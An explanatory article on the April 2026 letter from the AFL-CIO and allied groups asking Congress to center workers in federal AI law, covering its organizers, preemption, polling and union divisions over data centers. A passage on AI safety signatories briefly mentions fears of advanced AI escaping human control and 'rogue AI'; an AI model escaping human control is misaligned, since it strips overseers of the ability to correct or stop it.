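# The April 2026 letter from the AFL-CIO and 39 other groups asking Congress for worker protections in AI law

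## The letter, its organizers and the law in April 2026

On 28 April 2026, the AFL-CIO, the largest federation of labor unions in the United States, and 39 other American organizations sent Congress a letter about artificial intelligence (AI) in the workplace. The signers included labor unions, civil rights groups and technology policy groups. They asked that any federal law on AI put workers at its center and leave states free to pass stronger protections.

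The letter is about 600 words long without the signatures. It opens "Dear Member of Congress", names no bill and contains no draft legal text. The organizers published it the same day in the Economic Policy Institute's *Forty organizations call on Congress to center workers in federal AI legislation*.

Four organizations led the effort: the Economic Policy Institute (EPI), We Build Progress, the AFL-CIO Tech Institute and Workshop. The trade publication HR Dive named the same four as having "spearheaded" the letter. The AFL-CIO and its Tech Institute signed separately and count as two of the 40 signatories. Some signatories are unions, but most are not. News coverage still tended to treat it as a union letter. The day after the letter, for example, the legal news service Law360 ran a brief by Elletson (2026), *Unions Ask Congress To Enact Worker-Friendly AI Legislation*.

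The letter had 40 signatories when it went to Congress, but the published version now lists 42 under the same text. According to a note on the Economic Policy Institute's updated page, *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026), the two later signatories had joined by 7 May. They are the Future of Life Institute, which works on the dangers of advanced AI, and the charity Oxfam America.

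### The four lead organizations

The AFL-CIO is a federation that lobbies, campaigns and does research on behalf of its member unions, which negotiate with employers. In October 2025 it counted 63 member unions and nearly 15 million workers. That total includes workers abroad, according to the National Press Club's *AFL-CIO President Liz Shuler to discuss AI and the future of work*, which puts all union members in the United States at about 14.7 million in 2025, a tenth of the workforce it counts.

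The AFL-CIO's Technology Institute is a separate nonprofit with a charity's tax status, which limits how much lobbying it may do. According to one of its job advertisements, the institute launched in 2021, and the idea came from a 2019 AFL-CIO commission on the future of work. It aims to give workers and unions a say in how companies develop technology and how governments regulate it. In February 2026 it announced Lauren McFerran as its new executive director (Smith, 2026, *Former NLRB Chairman Joins AFL-CIO Tech Institute*). McFerran had chaired the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that enforces the right to form a union.

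The Economic Policy Institute (EPI) is a think tank in Washington that studies how economic trends and policies affect working people. It calls itself independent. In 2024 it got 78 percent of its money from foundations and 12 percent from unions, down from a union share of 27 percent in 2010 to 2014, according to EPI's *Describing EPI*. But the president of the AFL-CIO, Liz Shuler, chairs its board, and EPI's *Board of Directors* lists other union presidents as members, including the president of the Communications Workers of America (CWA), which also signed the letter.

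We Build Progress was formerly the Congressional Progressive Caucus Center, a name it shared with the caucus of left-wing Democrats in the House. According to CWA's *Pro-worker AI Advocacy Organizations*, it runs a working group on AI and lobbies Congress. Its worker power director, Sara Steffens, served two terms as CWA's secretary-treasurer. In *Testimony of Sara Steffens*, she told a House subcommittee that the work includes "building coalition tables around labor and AI policy", the kind of organizing a joint letter requires.

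Workshop is the smallest and least known of the four. Former government appointees started it in July 2020 as a passion project. It now draws on people who served under Presidents Obama and Biden to help worker groups turn their demands into proposals a federal agency could adopt. Idealist's *Workshop*, a profile on a nonprofit jobs site, describes a small team operating as a project of Community Change, a national anti-poverty organization. Two Workshop fellows had already written about AI policy in the Economic Policy Institute's *Protecting and empowering workers in an age of artificial intelligence*.

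The letter came out of a network of overlapping groups that already worked together, so the joint position of the four lead organizations is unsurprising. The breadth of the other signatures is more informative.

### The AFL-CIO's campaign on AI

The letter continued a campaign that the AFL-CIO had begun the year before. In the summer of 2025, its state federations set up a task force to push for AI safety laws in state legislatures. On 15 October 2025, the federation launched the Workers First Initiative on AI, which combined a set of principles with a national program to educate and mobilize members. Axios' *15 million workers vs. Big Tech's AI rush* (2025) contrasted the launch with President Trump's AI Action Plan, which directed federal agencies to remove regulation.

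The AFL-CIO published the principles as *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a four-page document with eight priorities. The first is stronger labor rights and more collective bargaining, in which a union and an employer negotiate a binding contract. The others cover harmful uses of AI at work, copyright, training, a role for workers in publicly funded research, transparency, government purchasing, and civil rights and democracy. Many of the demands are concrete. For example, employers would need a worker's consent to collect data, and workers could appeal an automated decision on pay or dismissal to a human being. The principles are far more specific than the letter that followed six months later, but the letter's other signatories did not sign them, so these demands should not be attributed to the letter.

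On 26 March 2026 the AFL-CIO and the Tech Institute held a Workers First AI Summit in Washington. The federation's own report, *This Is How We Build A Future That Works For All* (2026), says workers, lawmakers and policy experts attended. The engineers' union IFPTE, which had a speaker there, put the number at over 400. Union leaders at the summit called on Congress and the state legislatures for rules on AI. Weykamp (2026), in *Punching In*, doubted that the federal government would listen, because the White House had just sent Congress a framework for AI law that left out protection against discrimination at work.

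Shuler made the same argument at the National Press Club on 28 April, the day the letter went out. The club's *AFL-CIO's Shuler says AI will be labor's next big battleground* quotes her calling unregulated AI "the single biggest threat to working people of our lifetime". She said that labor was "anti-greed" and did not oppose technology itself. In her view, both parties had left a void on AI, and unions would hold politicians of either party to account in the 2026 midterms and the 2028 presidential election. Until Congress acted, unions would get what they could through bargaining and strikes.

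Shuler also presented a survey of more than 1,200 workers that the AFL-CIO had carried out over four months. Ninety-four percent said employers should tell workers when AI is monitoring them, but only 7 percent said their employer had done so, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AFL-CIO President Calls AI 'Single Biggest Threat to Working People* (2026). The gap is hard to interpret because only about half of the respondents said their employer used AI at all, and some of those employers may not use it for monitoring. The press club and Broadband Breakfast report the survey's main result differently. In the press club's version, 95 percent said employers should not use AI for hiring, firing or setting pay. In Broadband Breakfast's, 95 percent said a human, not a machine, should make those decisions, which would still allow software to advise. Broadband Breakfast's version is closer to the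 AFL-CIO's published principles, which call for human review of automated decisions rather than a ban on them.

The most serious claim in the speech concerned a death. According to the press club, an Amazon worker with back pain died on the job after an algorithm denied them reassignment. Broadband Breakfast described a worker who felt ill and received instructions from an AI system to keep working or be fired. The two accounts may describe the same case. Neither gives a name, place or date, so they illustrate the AFL-CIO's fears about automated management but are weak evidence of what happened.

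Neither report mentions the letter. The two were probably planned together, judging by the shared date and the Tech Institute's role as an organizer.

### Federal law and the uses of a letter

In April 2026 the United States had no comprehensive federal law on AI and, according to a We Build Progress briefing attached to Steffens' testimony, no comprehensive federal framework for AI in the workplace. Older laws on minimum wages and overtime, medical leave, discrimination and the right to organize still applied whatever tools an employer used. Some states had begun to write their own rules, and much of the argument in Washington was about whether states could keep them.

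That argument is about preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. The Constitution permits this because it makes federal law supreme. Congress can set a minimum standard, or "floor", which states may exceed, as many do with the federal minimum wage, or a maximum, or "ceiling", which they may not exceed. The issue was already in dispute when the signatories wrote, because President Trump had signed an executive order against state AI laws in December 2025 and the March 2026 framework called on Congress to override many of them. The signatories asked for "a floor, not a ceiling". *Voters Demand AI Guardrails and Trust Labor to Lead*, an article in the union publication The School Leader, later described the letter as urging Congress to reject the administration's push for preemption. That is a reasonable interpretation, though the letter never puts the request in those terms and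 uses the word "preempt" only once, to describe what Congress had already declined to do.

To change any of this, Congress would have to pass a bill. A member of the House or the Senate introduces one, and it goes to a committee, which can hold hearings, rewrite the text or take no action. Most bills go no further. A bill that gets out of committee needs a majority in the full chamber, and in the Senate it usually also needs 60 of the 100 votes to end debate. Both chambers must pass identical text. The president then signs or vetoes the bill, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. Republicans controlled both chambers and the White House in April 2026, so a bill that only Democrats supported had no realistic chance of becoming law.

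Outside groups have no formal part in any of these steps. They cannot introduce a bill or force a hearing by sending a letter, and no member of Congress has to answer one. But congressional staff can learn from a letter which organizations would support or oppose a bill, and members who already agree with it can cite it. Signing also publicly commits the organizations to a common position.

A 2023 letter making nearly the same request was not an especially encouraging precedent. That fall, while the Senate was holding closed-door forums on AI, 24 organizations wrote to the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, asking him to put workers and their rights at the center of the debate. Turkopticon, a group of online pieceworkers, complained in its press release *20+ Groups Tell Congress* that the forum held that day had 12 industry executives and one labor leader.

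Those forums belonged to the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, one of two bodies that the 2026 letter mentions by name. Its members were the Democrats Schumer and Martin Heinrich and the Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young. They held nine forums and on 15 May 2024 released a 31-page roadmap for AI policy, as Miller, Lennett and Hendrix (2024) reported in *US Senate AI Working Group Releases Policy Roadmap*. Its best-known recommendation was to spend at least $32 billion a year on AI research outside defense, according to Indiana University's *Federal Update* (2024). The four senators named changes to the workforce among the risks in their opening paragraph, and two lawyers, Brown and Hummel (2024), counted minimizing job displacement among the main takeaways in *Senate Group’s ‘Roadmap’ Is a Call to Action on AI Innovation*. It is impossible to tell whether the 2023 letter had anything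 to do with that. The roadmap was a guide for Senate committees and, as The Washington Times (2024) noted, proposed no specific legislation. The 2026 signatories pointed out that nearly two years later the Senate had yet to consider a comprehensive bill.

The other body is the House Democratic Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy. Hakeem Jeffries, who leads the House's Democratic minority, announced it on 9 December 2025. An earlier House task force on AI included both parties, but Jeffries said that Republicans had "abandoned" it, according to MLex's *US House Democrats launch 2026 commission on AI and the 'innovation economy'* (2025). The new commission includes only Democrats. Because it is not a committee of Congress, it cannot move a bill toward a vote.

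The House Democratic Commission on AI is tasked with building the party's expertise on AI during 2026. *Leader Jeffries Announces New House Democratic Commission on AI* (Office of Rep. Zoe Lofgren, 2025) says it will work with "the innovation community, relevant stakeholders and committees of jurisdiction". Labor is presumably among the stakeholders. The three co-chairs are Valerie Foushee (North Carolina), Josh Gottheimer (New Jersey) and Ted Lieu (California). Zoe Lofgren and Frank Pallone are additional co-chairs because they are the senior Democrats on the science committee and the energy and commerce committee. The Education and Workforce Committee, which handles labor law, has no equivalent seat.

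The choice of co-chairs drew immediate criticism. Sludge's *The Democrats' New AI Panel Is Led by Big Tech Allies* (2025) reported that Gottheimer owned up to tens of millions of dollars in stock in technology companies that wanted to stop states from regulating AI. In January, the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group, objected to all three co-chairs in its *Letter to Jeffries on AI Commission* (2026) and faulted Lieu for warning against moving quickly on regulation. Pallone, however, already agreed with the AFL-CIO letter's signatories on state law. In Route Fifty's *New House commission to scrutinize AI's impact on the economy*, he rejected "blanket moratoriums" on state rules and said that Congress should learn from the states.

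The April letter names none of the five. It urges the commission to give most weight to the advice of members who understand why workers need "strong labor protections" and how AI is affecting the economy. Given the list of co-chairs, this seems to be a polite complaint about who was missing from that list.

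## What the letter asks Congress to do

The signatories made five requests. They asked Congress to act now, put workers at the center of any broad AI law, and set a federal minimum that states may exceed. They also warned against a law too narrow or rigid to keep up with AI, and asked the House Democratic Commission to rely on members who know labor issues. These requests take up perhaps a third of the letter, and most of the rest is factual claims and accusations.

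### The text in order

The letter opens with two paragraphs of claims about employers. In the first, the signatories wrote cautiously that AI at work "has the potential to affect" workers' lives and may expose them to discrimination or violate their privacy. In the second, they wrote more bluntly that employers have for years used algorithmic systems "in ways that harm workers", and that AI is making the problem worse in a labor market that already favors employers. The letter contains no example, number or source to support these claims.

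The groups next demand urgent action, citing the Senate's failure to consider a comprehensive bill. In the letter's only praise, they applaud members of Congress who have introduced bills on civil rights, workplace surveillance and labor market data, but they name neither the bills nor their sponsors. In the same paragraph, they make a general request to put workers at the center of reform and a narrower request that the House Democratic Commission give weight to certain members' recommendations. HR Dive combined the two, reporting that the groups had called on the commission, which cannot advance legislation, to make federal reforms center on workers.

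The next two paragraphs, about a quarter of the text, are mostly accusations. The signatories charged the Trump administration with "corporate capture" and with doing "the bidding of tech oligarchs". They said the December executive order infringed states' rights, and that the industry had spent hundreds of millions of dollars pressing Congress to block state laws. Congress had declined to block them, they said, because enough members of both parties "recognize the dangers posed by AI". That is a guess about motives, since some of those members may simply have disliked Washington overruling their states.

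All this is awkward in a letter addressed to every member of a Republican-controlled Congress. The appeal to states' rights could attract some conservatives, but the line about oligarchs probably would not. One signatory, the Consumer Federation of America, announced the letter on 1 May in *CFA Joins 40 Groups Calling on Congress to Center Workers* (2026), which reprints only the first four paragraphs and links to the rest. The excerpt stops just before the criticism of Trump, though the cut may only have been for length.

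After a paragraph on polling, the letter closes with the requests about state law and rigidity, and a final appeal to Congress to act.

### How to tell whether Congress has met the requests

The signatories did not say what would satisfy them. The tests in this table are inferences from their wording.

| Request | Wording in the letter | Evidence that would meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Act now | "It is urgent that Congress take action" | Congress passes a comprehensive AI law before its term ends in January 2027 |
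| Put workers at the center | "must also center the impacts of AI on workers" | The law places binding duties on employers, beyond training and studies |
| Rely on members with labor expertise | "center the recommendations of members with expertise" | The House Democratic Commission adopts those members' proposals |
| Set a federal minimum | "a floor, not a ceiling" | The law protects workers in every state and lets states go further |
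| Avoid a narrow or rigid framework | "so narrow or rigid that it fails to keep up" | The law covers tools by what they do and provides a way to update the rules |

The request for a federal minimum is the easiest to check, because a bill's text should show which state laws it would override. But a bill that left state laws alone would meet only half the request if it added no protections of its own. The signatories noted that some states are not acting and said that Congress "must provide a baseline of protection" for people everywhere.

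The letter calls for quick action but sets no deadline, though bills that have not passed by the end of a Congress die and have to be reintroduced. Speed alone is a poor test of Congress's response, because a law that quickly wiped out state protections would be the outcome the signatories most wanted to avoid.

"Center" has no legal meaning, so a sponsor could claim to have centered workers by adding a paragraph about their importance or funding a study. The test in the table is stricter than the word requires, but it fits the signatories' references to "guardrails" and "strong labor protections".

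The Congressional Labor Caucus, a group of House members who work on labor issues, had already made a more specific version of the request about the House Democratic Commission. In a letter of 5 March, the Congressional Labor Caucus (2026) recommended that the commission "encourage frequent participation and consultation" with the caucus's members. The commission could hold many meetings and ignore what it heard, so finding the caucus's proposals in its publications would be better evidence that it had listened. The April signatories wrote to Congress as a whole, but one of them, The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, later wrote directly to the commission's three co-chairs in its *Civil Rights Letter to House Democratic AI Commission* (2026) of 16 July.

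The warning about rigidity is the hardest to judge, since nobody can know whether a law has kept up with AI until some years after it passes. Congress usually keeps a law current by letting an agency rewrite the detailed rules, but an agency that can strengthen rules can also weaken them, a risk the signatories did not discuss. Signatories who thought the current administration was serving the technology industry had reason to want some protections fixed in the law itself. The request for a federal minimum is therefore important, because an outdated federal law does less damage if states remain free to go further.

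### What the letter leaves out

The letter proposes no agency to enforce the law, no penalty for employers who break it and no right for workers to sue. It also doesn't ask Congress to ban any use of AI or regulate layoffs. More surprisingly for a letter the AFL-CIO organized, the text above the signatures never mentions unions or collective bargaining, the first priority in the AFL-CIO's own principles.

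The White House's March 2026 framework recommended that Congress create no new federal rulemaking body for AI and rely on existing agencies and industry-led standards, according to HR Dive. The signatories criticized the framework for what it would do to state laws, but they did not respond to this recommendation or say who should police employers instead.

There is a good practical reason for the letter to be this vague, since dozens of organizations have to agree on each specific demand, and labor and its allies do not agree on everything. Axios' *Unions prepare for battle over AI in 2028 elections* (2026) reported from the AFL-CIO's convention in June that unions saw work for their members in building data centers and did not back the moratorium that some of their allies in Congress wanted. The letter does not mention data centers.

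The lead organizations' later work also suggests that the letter was kept broad to attract more signatories. On 30 November 2026, the four published a more specific policy brief without the other signatories. Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI*, by Margaret Poydock and Samantha Sanders, calls for bills like the PRO Act, which would make it easier to form unions. It was the second in a series, after a brief on unemployment insurance. The four may have worked out some of these positions only after April, but their support for the PRO Act was not new.

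Still, a large coalition can take a position on a specific bill. In June, more than 130 organizations signed a letter against the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, according to Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Joins Letter Calling on Congress* (2026). That letter also asked for "a strong federal floor". The AFL-CIO wrote alone in 2025, when its *Letter Opposing Legislation that Would Ban State Regulation on AI* asked House members to strip one provision from the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. Agreeing on what to oppose is presumably easier than agreeing on a program, but both letters told lawmakers exactly what the senders wanted them to do, and the April letter did not.

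This lets lawmakers agree with the letter and do nothing. In the same month, Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat, and Representative Brian Fitzpatrick, a Republican, wrote that "worker-centered guardrails" should be foundational in federal AI policy. FedScoop reported that AFL-CIO president Liz Shuler applauded them for "standing with workers". Kelly and Fitzpatrick may well have meant it, and support from both parties is worth having, but endorsing "worker-centered guardrails" doesn't commit either of them to a vote.

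By July some frustration was showing. Axios' *Inside the AI protections union workers are winning* (2026) quoted a complaint that too many elected officials were "taking a lot of credit for holding a roundtable". Lauren McFerran of the AFL-CIO Tech Institute called federal progress "baby steps" and blamed the size of lobbying budgets. She had a point about the lobbying, but general requests make it easier to take credit for a roundtable. The signatories could have named the bills they were praising, which might have required all 40 groups to agree on a list but would have given congressional staff somewhere to start.

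### The polls in the letter

The signatories wrote that the push to deregulate AI and block state laws "is not what the public wants." They said that 88 percent of Democrats and 79 percent of Republicans favor keeping "existing rules for AI security", and that 63 percent of Democrats and 59 percent of Republicans want new regulations to protect society. They named no source. Both pairs of numbers match published surveys, and neither survey question was about workers.

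The higher pair matches a Gallup survey published in September 2025. Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit, questioned 3,128 American adults online in April and May 2025 (Uchida, 2025). The survey was about a year old when the signatories called it "recent", and it predated the two policies they were criticizing, the executive order and the March 2026 framework.

Vigers and Lall, in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, report that when asked to choose, 80 percent of respondents wanted the government to maintain rules for "AI safety and data security" even if AI developed more slowly, while 9 percent wanted it to develop AI as fast as possible even if that meant fewer rules. This is stronger evidence than the letter suggests in one respect, because those who chose the rules accepted slower development. But the signatories shortened "AI safety and data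 security" to "AI security". Someone worried about hackers stealing their bank details could have chosen the rules without considering how employers use AI. Gallup did not ask which rules people wanted to keep.

Fifty-four percent of the respondents said the US government should make the rules for private AI companies, and 53 percent said companies should work together on a shared set. Gallup's *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026) reports a later survey of 3,152 adults, conducted in June 2026, in which 66 percent supported on-the-job training in AI skills. The April letter does not include a request for such training.

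The lower pair of figures matches *Views of AI and data centers* (Russell, Smith and Cousens, 2025), a report for Navigator Research. The polling firm Global Strategy Group surveyed 1,000 registered voters from an opt-in online panel between 4 and 8 December 2025. The margin of error was 3.1 percentage points for the whole sample and larger for each party. Sixty percent said there should be more regulation of AI "to limit its potential negative impact on society". The signatories quoted the results for Democrats and Republicans but not the 52 percent for independents.

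Navigator is not a neutral source, since its advisory committee consists largely of people from progressive organizations and includes Mike Podhorzer of the AFL-CIO. Its numbers may still be right, and Russell and colleagues also reported that few voters ranked AI as a top issue, a finding less helpful to the signatories. The report mentions workers in connection with data centers, where high-paying union jobs were among the benefits that appealed most to voters.

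Both surveys support the claim that most Americans in both parties want AI regulated, but they do not show that the public wants federal protections for workers or objects to preemption. Neither survey's published results include a question on whether Congress or the states should write the rules, though the signatories cite the surveys to settle that dispute.

The letter could have cited better evidence. In a July 2025 survey by the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation, 79 percent wanted the government to test AI programs that make major decisions about people's lives, including decisions on employment. The program's *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025) reports slightly higher support among Republicans (84 percent) than Democrats (81 percent). A more recent survey suggests that "bipartisan consensus" somewhat overstates the agreement on regulation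 in general. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed adults in February and March and found that 65 percent thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, including 77 percent of Democrats but only 53 percent of Republicans.

### The AFL-CIO's own polling

Shortly after the letter went out, the AFL-CIO released a poll about AI and workers with Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm. The letter cites none of the poll's results. Of those polled, 85 percent agreed that workers must know if AI is monitoring them, and 79 percent opposed using AI without meaningful human oversight. Seventy-eight percent said workers should share in the profits from AI, and 72 percent wanted workers to have a voice in how employers introduce it. The School Leader, which published these figures, gave no sample size, dates or question wording, so they are hard to evaluate.

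A second poll, by David Binder Research, followed on 12 May. The AFL-CIO press release announcing it, *New Polling*, presents this poll, the Data for Progress surveys and a set of focus groups as one body of research on the federation's AI principles. The AFL-CIO presumably paid for all of it.

Accounts of the Binder sample differ. People's World's *Voters trust unions over corporations to deal with AI* says that the firm surveyed 1,164 registered voters in mid-April, including an extra group of 364 union members. The Guardian's *US Workers Overwhelmingly Support Union-Backed Policies on AI, Poll Says* (2026) gives the number as 1,588, surveyed between 14 and 22 April. People's World reports a margin of error of 2.9 points, which is about right for the smaller number. Shuler had said on 28 April that more than 1,200 workers were surveyed over four months, but her figures on monitoring were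 the same. The press release also calls the respondents "working people", but registered voters include people who are retired or out of work.

In the Binder poll, support for disclosing AI monitoring and for leaving final employment decisions to humans was above 90 percent, as Shuler had said in April. Strengthening union contracts had the least support of the protections tested, at 75 percent. Eighty-five percent said workers should have a say in how technology for their jobs is designed, compared with the 72 percent in the Data for Progress poll who wanted a voice. The two polls' questions were not identical, and the 13-point gap suggests that the wording made a difference. The AFL-CIO reported gaps of only 3 to 6 points between Democrats and Republicans on transparency, human oversight and worker voice.

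The AFL-CIO overstated one result when it said in its press release that working people "overwhelmingly trust unions" to deliver protections from AI. In the figures that People's World reported, 38 percent of voters rated unions positively on AI, 12 percent rated them negatively, and about half did neither. Unions were rated far better than employers or either party, but mostly because the others were rated so poorly.

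Support above 90 percent is also easier to get when a protection appears to have no drawbacks, and the published accounts of the Binder poll mention no question about trade-offs. Groundwork Collaborative, a progressive economic policy group, did include one in a poll it ran with Data for Progress and Workshop, one of the letter's four lead organizations. Seventy-four percent of voters said legal protections for workers against AI outweighed higher business costs or slower innovation. The sponsors have an obvious interest in that answer, but their question is much closer to what the letter asks of Congress than either question the signatories quoted.

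## Who signed the letter and who did not

Unions account for fewer than a quarter of the letter's signatures. The table sorts all 42 names on the Economic Policy Institute's updated list by type of organization. Some fit more than one type, so the counts are approximate.

| Kind | Number | Signatories |
|---|---|---|
| Unions and federations | 9 | AFL-CIO; AFL-CIO Tech Institute; American Federation of Teachers (AFT); American Federation of State, County and Municipal Employees (AFSCME); California School Employees Association; Communications Workers of America (CWA); Service Employees International Union (SEIU); United Food and Commercial Workers; Writers Guild of America West |
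| Worker advocates and employment lawyers | 11 | National Domestic Workers Alliance; Care in Action; National Employment Lawyers Association; National Institute for Workers' Rights; National Employment Law Project; Legal Aid Justice Center; Jobs With Justice; National Black Worker Center; Working Partnerships USA; National Association of Voice Actors; Workshop |
| Civil rights and women's groups | 4 | The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights; National Action Network; National Partnership for Women & Families; National Women's Law Center |
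| Consumer and technology policy groups | 6 | California Initiative for Technology and Democracy; Center for Democracy & Technology; Consumer Federation of America; Data & Society; Public Citizen; TechTonic Justice |
| Faith and investor groups | 3 | Interfaith Center on Corporate Responsibility; Open MIC; United Church of Christ Media Justice Ministry |
| AI safety groups | 3 | Americans for Responsible Innovation; Encode AI; Future of Life Institute |
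| Think tanks and other advocacy groups | 6 | Center for Oil & Gas Organizing; The Century Foundation; Economic Policy Institute; Louisiana Progress; Oxfam America; We Build Progress |

The Future of Life Institute and Oxfam America signed after delivery, so the copy Congress received listed only two AI safety groups. The number of unions is debatable. *40 Organizations* (2026), an article on the news site WNYLaborToday, also lists nine labor organizations, but it omits one union, the California School Employees Association, and includes the National Association of Voice Actors, which is not a union.

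Some of the 42 groups are connected to one another. The Tech Institute is part of the AFL-CIO, Care in Action is a sister organization of the National Domestic Workers Alliance, and the National Institute for Workers' Rights is tied to the National Employment Lawyers Association. Still, the list extends well beyond the lead organizations and groups close to them.

### What the signatories want from a law

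The unions mostly want more control over AI at work, and few want to ban it. In June 2025, NewsGuild-CWA (2025), the journalists' union within CWA, told senators that it did not oppose the use of AI and had won more than three dozen contracts that cover it. The Economic Policy Institute's *How a ban on enforcing state AI regulation harms worker power* similarly calls for federal standards and for workers to have power over workplace technology, ideally through collective bargaining.

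A union contract protects only the people it covers, a point Randi Weingarten, the AFT's president, made in Bloomberg Law's *Trump's AI Plan Leaves Labor Groups Wanting More Tech Guardrails*. Without a law, she said, "you're doing it contract by contract, court by court", and most American workers have no union.

Most of the worker advocates speak for people in that majority. Federal labor law gives nannies and house cleaners no right to bargain collectively, for example, so the National Domestic Workers Alliance has to get protections from legislatures. Members of the National Employment Lawyers Association represent workers in court and presumably want a right to sue, which the letter does not request.

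The civil rights and women's groups are mainly concerned about discrimination by software, whether it is screening job applicants or deciding who gets a loan. Consumer and technology policy groups also care about privacy and whether outsiders can check how a company's systems work. The faith and investor groups pressure companies through their shareholders, which is easier when companies must disclose what they are doing.

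These aims overlap on automated decisions, since nearly all the signatories want people to know when software is used to judge them and to be able to challenge the result. They also overlap on preemption, because a federal law that overrode state laws could eliminate rules on hiring, privacy and consumer protection all at once. That helps explain why the letter is firmest about state law.

### Labor and the AI safety groups

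The AI safety groups that signed are the least obvious allies for a union federation. They worry mainly that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, for instance by escaping human control, but the letter does not mention catastrophic risk. The Future of Life Institute is best known for a 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Americans for Responsible Innovation lobbies in Washington, and Encode AI began as a student group.

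The two sides had a common interest in the fight over state law. Encode AI co-sponsored a 2025 California law that makes the largest developers publish safety plans, and broad preemption would threaten that law along with state rules on workplace monitoring. The two sides also had some contact before the letter. The Economic Policy Institute's fact sheet against the 2025 ban on state AI laws links to a letter from state policymakers that Americans for Responsible Innovation hosts.

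Negotiations could split this alliance. If Congress offered strict rules for the largest AI developers but overrode state laws on hiring and monitoring, a safety group might find the offer hard to refuse, while the unions would lose the protections they wanted. An offer that kept those state laws but left out the rules for developers might tempt the unions and would leave the safety groups without what they wanted.

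By the autumn, though, one union leader, Weingarten, had moved a long way toward the safety groups. She appeared at the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington on 15 September, and her column five days later, AFT's *AI safety must be the priority* (2026), includes a photograph of the event. VitalLaw's *AFT president says 'AI safety must be the priority'* quotes her argument that warnings that rogue AI could extinguish humanity are "no longer the stuff of science fiction".

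In *We Must Keep Humans in Control*, Weingarten (2026) called on 1 December for an immediate pause on frontier AI systems that pose potentially catastrophic risks, until there are enforceable and independently verified safeguards. She also wants to prohibit AI systems from improving themselves. The April letter proposes nothing similar, and the other unions that signed it may not agree with her.

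### The unions missing from the list

In June 2025, ten months before the letter, the AFL-CIO assembled a much larger group of unions. It and 29 other national labor organizations asked senators to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. *Unions Urge Senators to Remove Ban on State-Level AI Accountability Laws*, a release from the federation's transportation department (TTD), lists all 30. The AFL-CIO's own version of the announcement gives the number of organizations besides the federation as 32, so a few more may have signed late.

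Only five of those 30 signed the 2026 letter in their own names: the AFL-CIO, the AFT, AFSCME, SEIU and the United Food and Commercial Workers. For two others, a related union signed instead. The flight attendants' branch of CWA signed in 2025, and CWA itself signed in 2026. The Writers Guild's eastern union signed the 2025 letter, and its western union signed the 2026 one.

The large unions that signed in 2025 but not in 2026 include the United Auto Workers, the United Steelworkers, the Machinists, UNITE HERE, National Nurses United and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. Five building trades unions that signed in 2025 also did not sign in 2026. They represent electrical workers, sheet metal workers, boilermakers, elevator constructors and painters.

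There is little evidence that these unions disagreed with the letter. The AFL-CIO signs as a federation. In November 2025, the AFL-CIO (2025) wrote to House members "on behalf of the 64 affiliated unions" about another attempt to block state laws. It may have seen no need to collect each union's signature for a letter whose organizers wanted a mixed coalition anyway.

The three missing unions also have little in common. *Why unions are split over AI as data centers take off* (Bomey, 2026) reports that Shawn Fain, the president of the United Auto Workers, has attacked the "corporate narrative" that technology should be used to cut jobs. National Nurses United wants to stop data center construction, while the electrical workers' union is lobbying to keep it going. A single objection to the letter is unlikely to explain why all three did not sign.

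The AFL-CIO cannot speak for unions that have left it, such as the Teamsters and the West Coast longshore union, the ILWU. Neither union is on either list, but both opposed the 2025 ban. The Teamsters' *Stop the Big Tech Power Grab* asked supporters to email their senators, and the ILWU (2025) wrote to senators on behalf of more than 40,000 workers to reject a last-minute compromise.

### The dispute over data centers

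Unions disagree most sharply about data centers. North America's Building Trades Unions (NABTU) is an alliance of 14 construction unions with over 3 million members in the United States and Canada. On 11 March 2026, it announced a partnership with OpenAI to expand apprenticeships (NABTU, 2026). OpenAI agreed to support TradesFutures, a nonprofit that brings people into union construction careers, and both sides promised "constructive engagement" on subjects including policy, labor standards and safety.

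The first project followed on 20 April, eight days before the letter. According to NABTU's *North America's Building Trades Unions Announce Data Center Agreement* (2026), more than 2,500 union tradespeople and apprentices will build a campus for OpenAI and Oracle in Saline Township, Michigan. A day later, Axios's *Microsoft partners with construction unions on AI boom* (2026) reported that NABTU and Microsoft would offer free AI courses to construction workers.

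These unions need the work that data centers provide. *Why Isn't American Labor Leading the Fight Against AI?* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) points out that without data centers, private nonresidential construction spending would have fallen by nearly 8 percent in the year to June 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that one Boilermakers local in southwestern Pennsylvania had gone four years without recruiting an apprentice and was now putting together a class of over 200. In E&E News' *Unions flex muscle as states weigh data center rules*, the head of Virginia's building trades council sounded baffled by the backlash against data centers: "Now all of the sudden everyone is against it."

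In May, the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers (IBEW) urged its roughly 900,000 members to press Congress to reject any ban on building data centers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Labor Unions Divided Over Data Center Construction, AI Use* (2026). In September, the IBEW and four other construction unions joined OpenAI, SoftBank, the investment firm Blackstone and its data center company QTS in the American Infrastructure Alliance. The alliance hopes to prevent construction bans by helping states write standards, starting with campaigns in seven states, according to Nichols's *AI giants, unions join forces for data center fight* (2026).

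National Nurses United has endorsed a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez that would halt new data centers until AI safeguards are in place. Sara Nelson, president of the flight attendants' union, also wants to slow down, but the union has not endorsed the bill.

The argument became public over the summer. In August, Don Slaiman, the political coordinator of an IBEW local whose members build data centers in Northern Virginia, defended the centers in *The New York Times*. Tyler Turner, the president of the Office and Professional Employees International Union, replied in *The Guardian* that labor must unite against building them because of the technology they make possible. Mills Rodrigo presents the exchange as a sign of a growing disagreement. The organizer Stephen Lerner took Turner's side in November, in an essay that Portside reprinted as *It's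 Time for Labor To Join the Fight Against Data Centers* (2026).

Turner's proposal would hurt the electricians far more than his own members, who would lose little. It would also be hard to carry out on building sites. According to figures Bloomberg Law cites, only about 11 percent of construction workers were in unions in 2025, so contractors could hire nonunion workers instead. United opposition from unions would have more effect in statehouses and city councils, where the companies have come to rely on their support.

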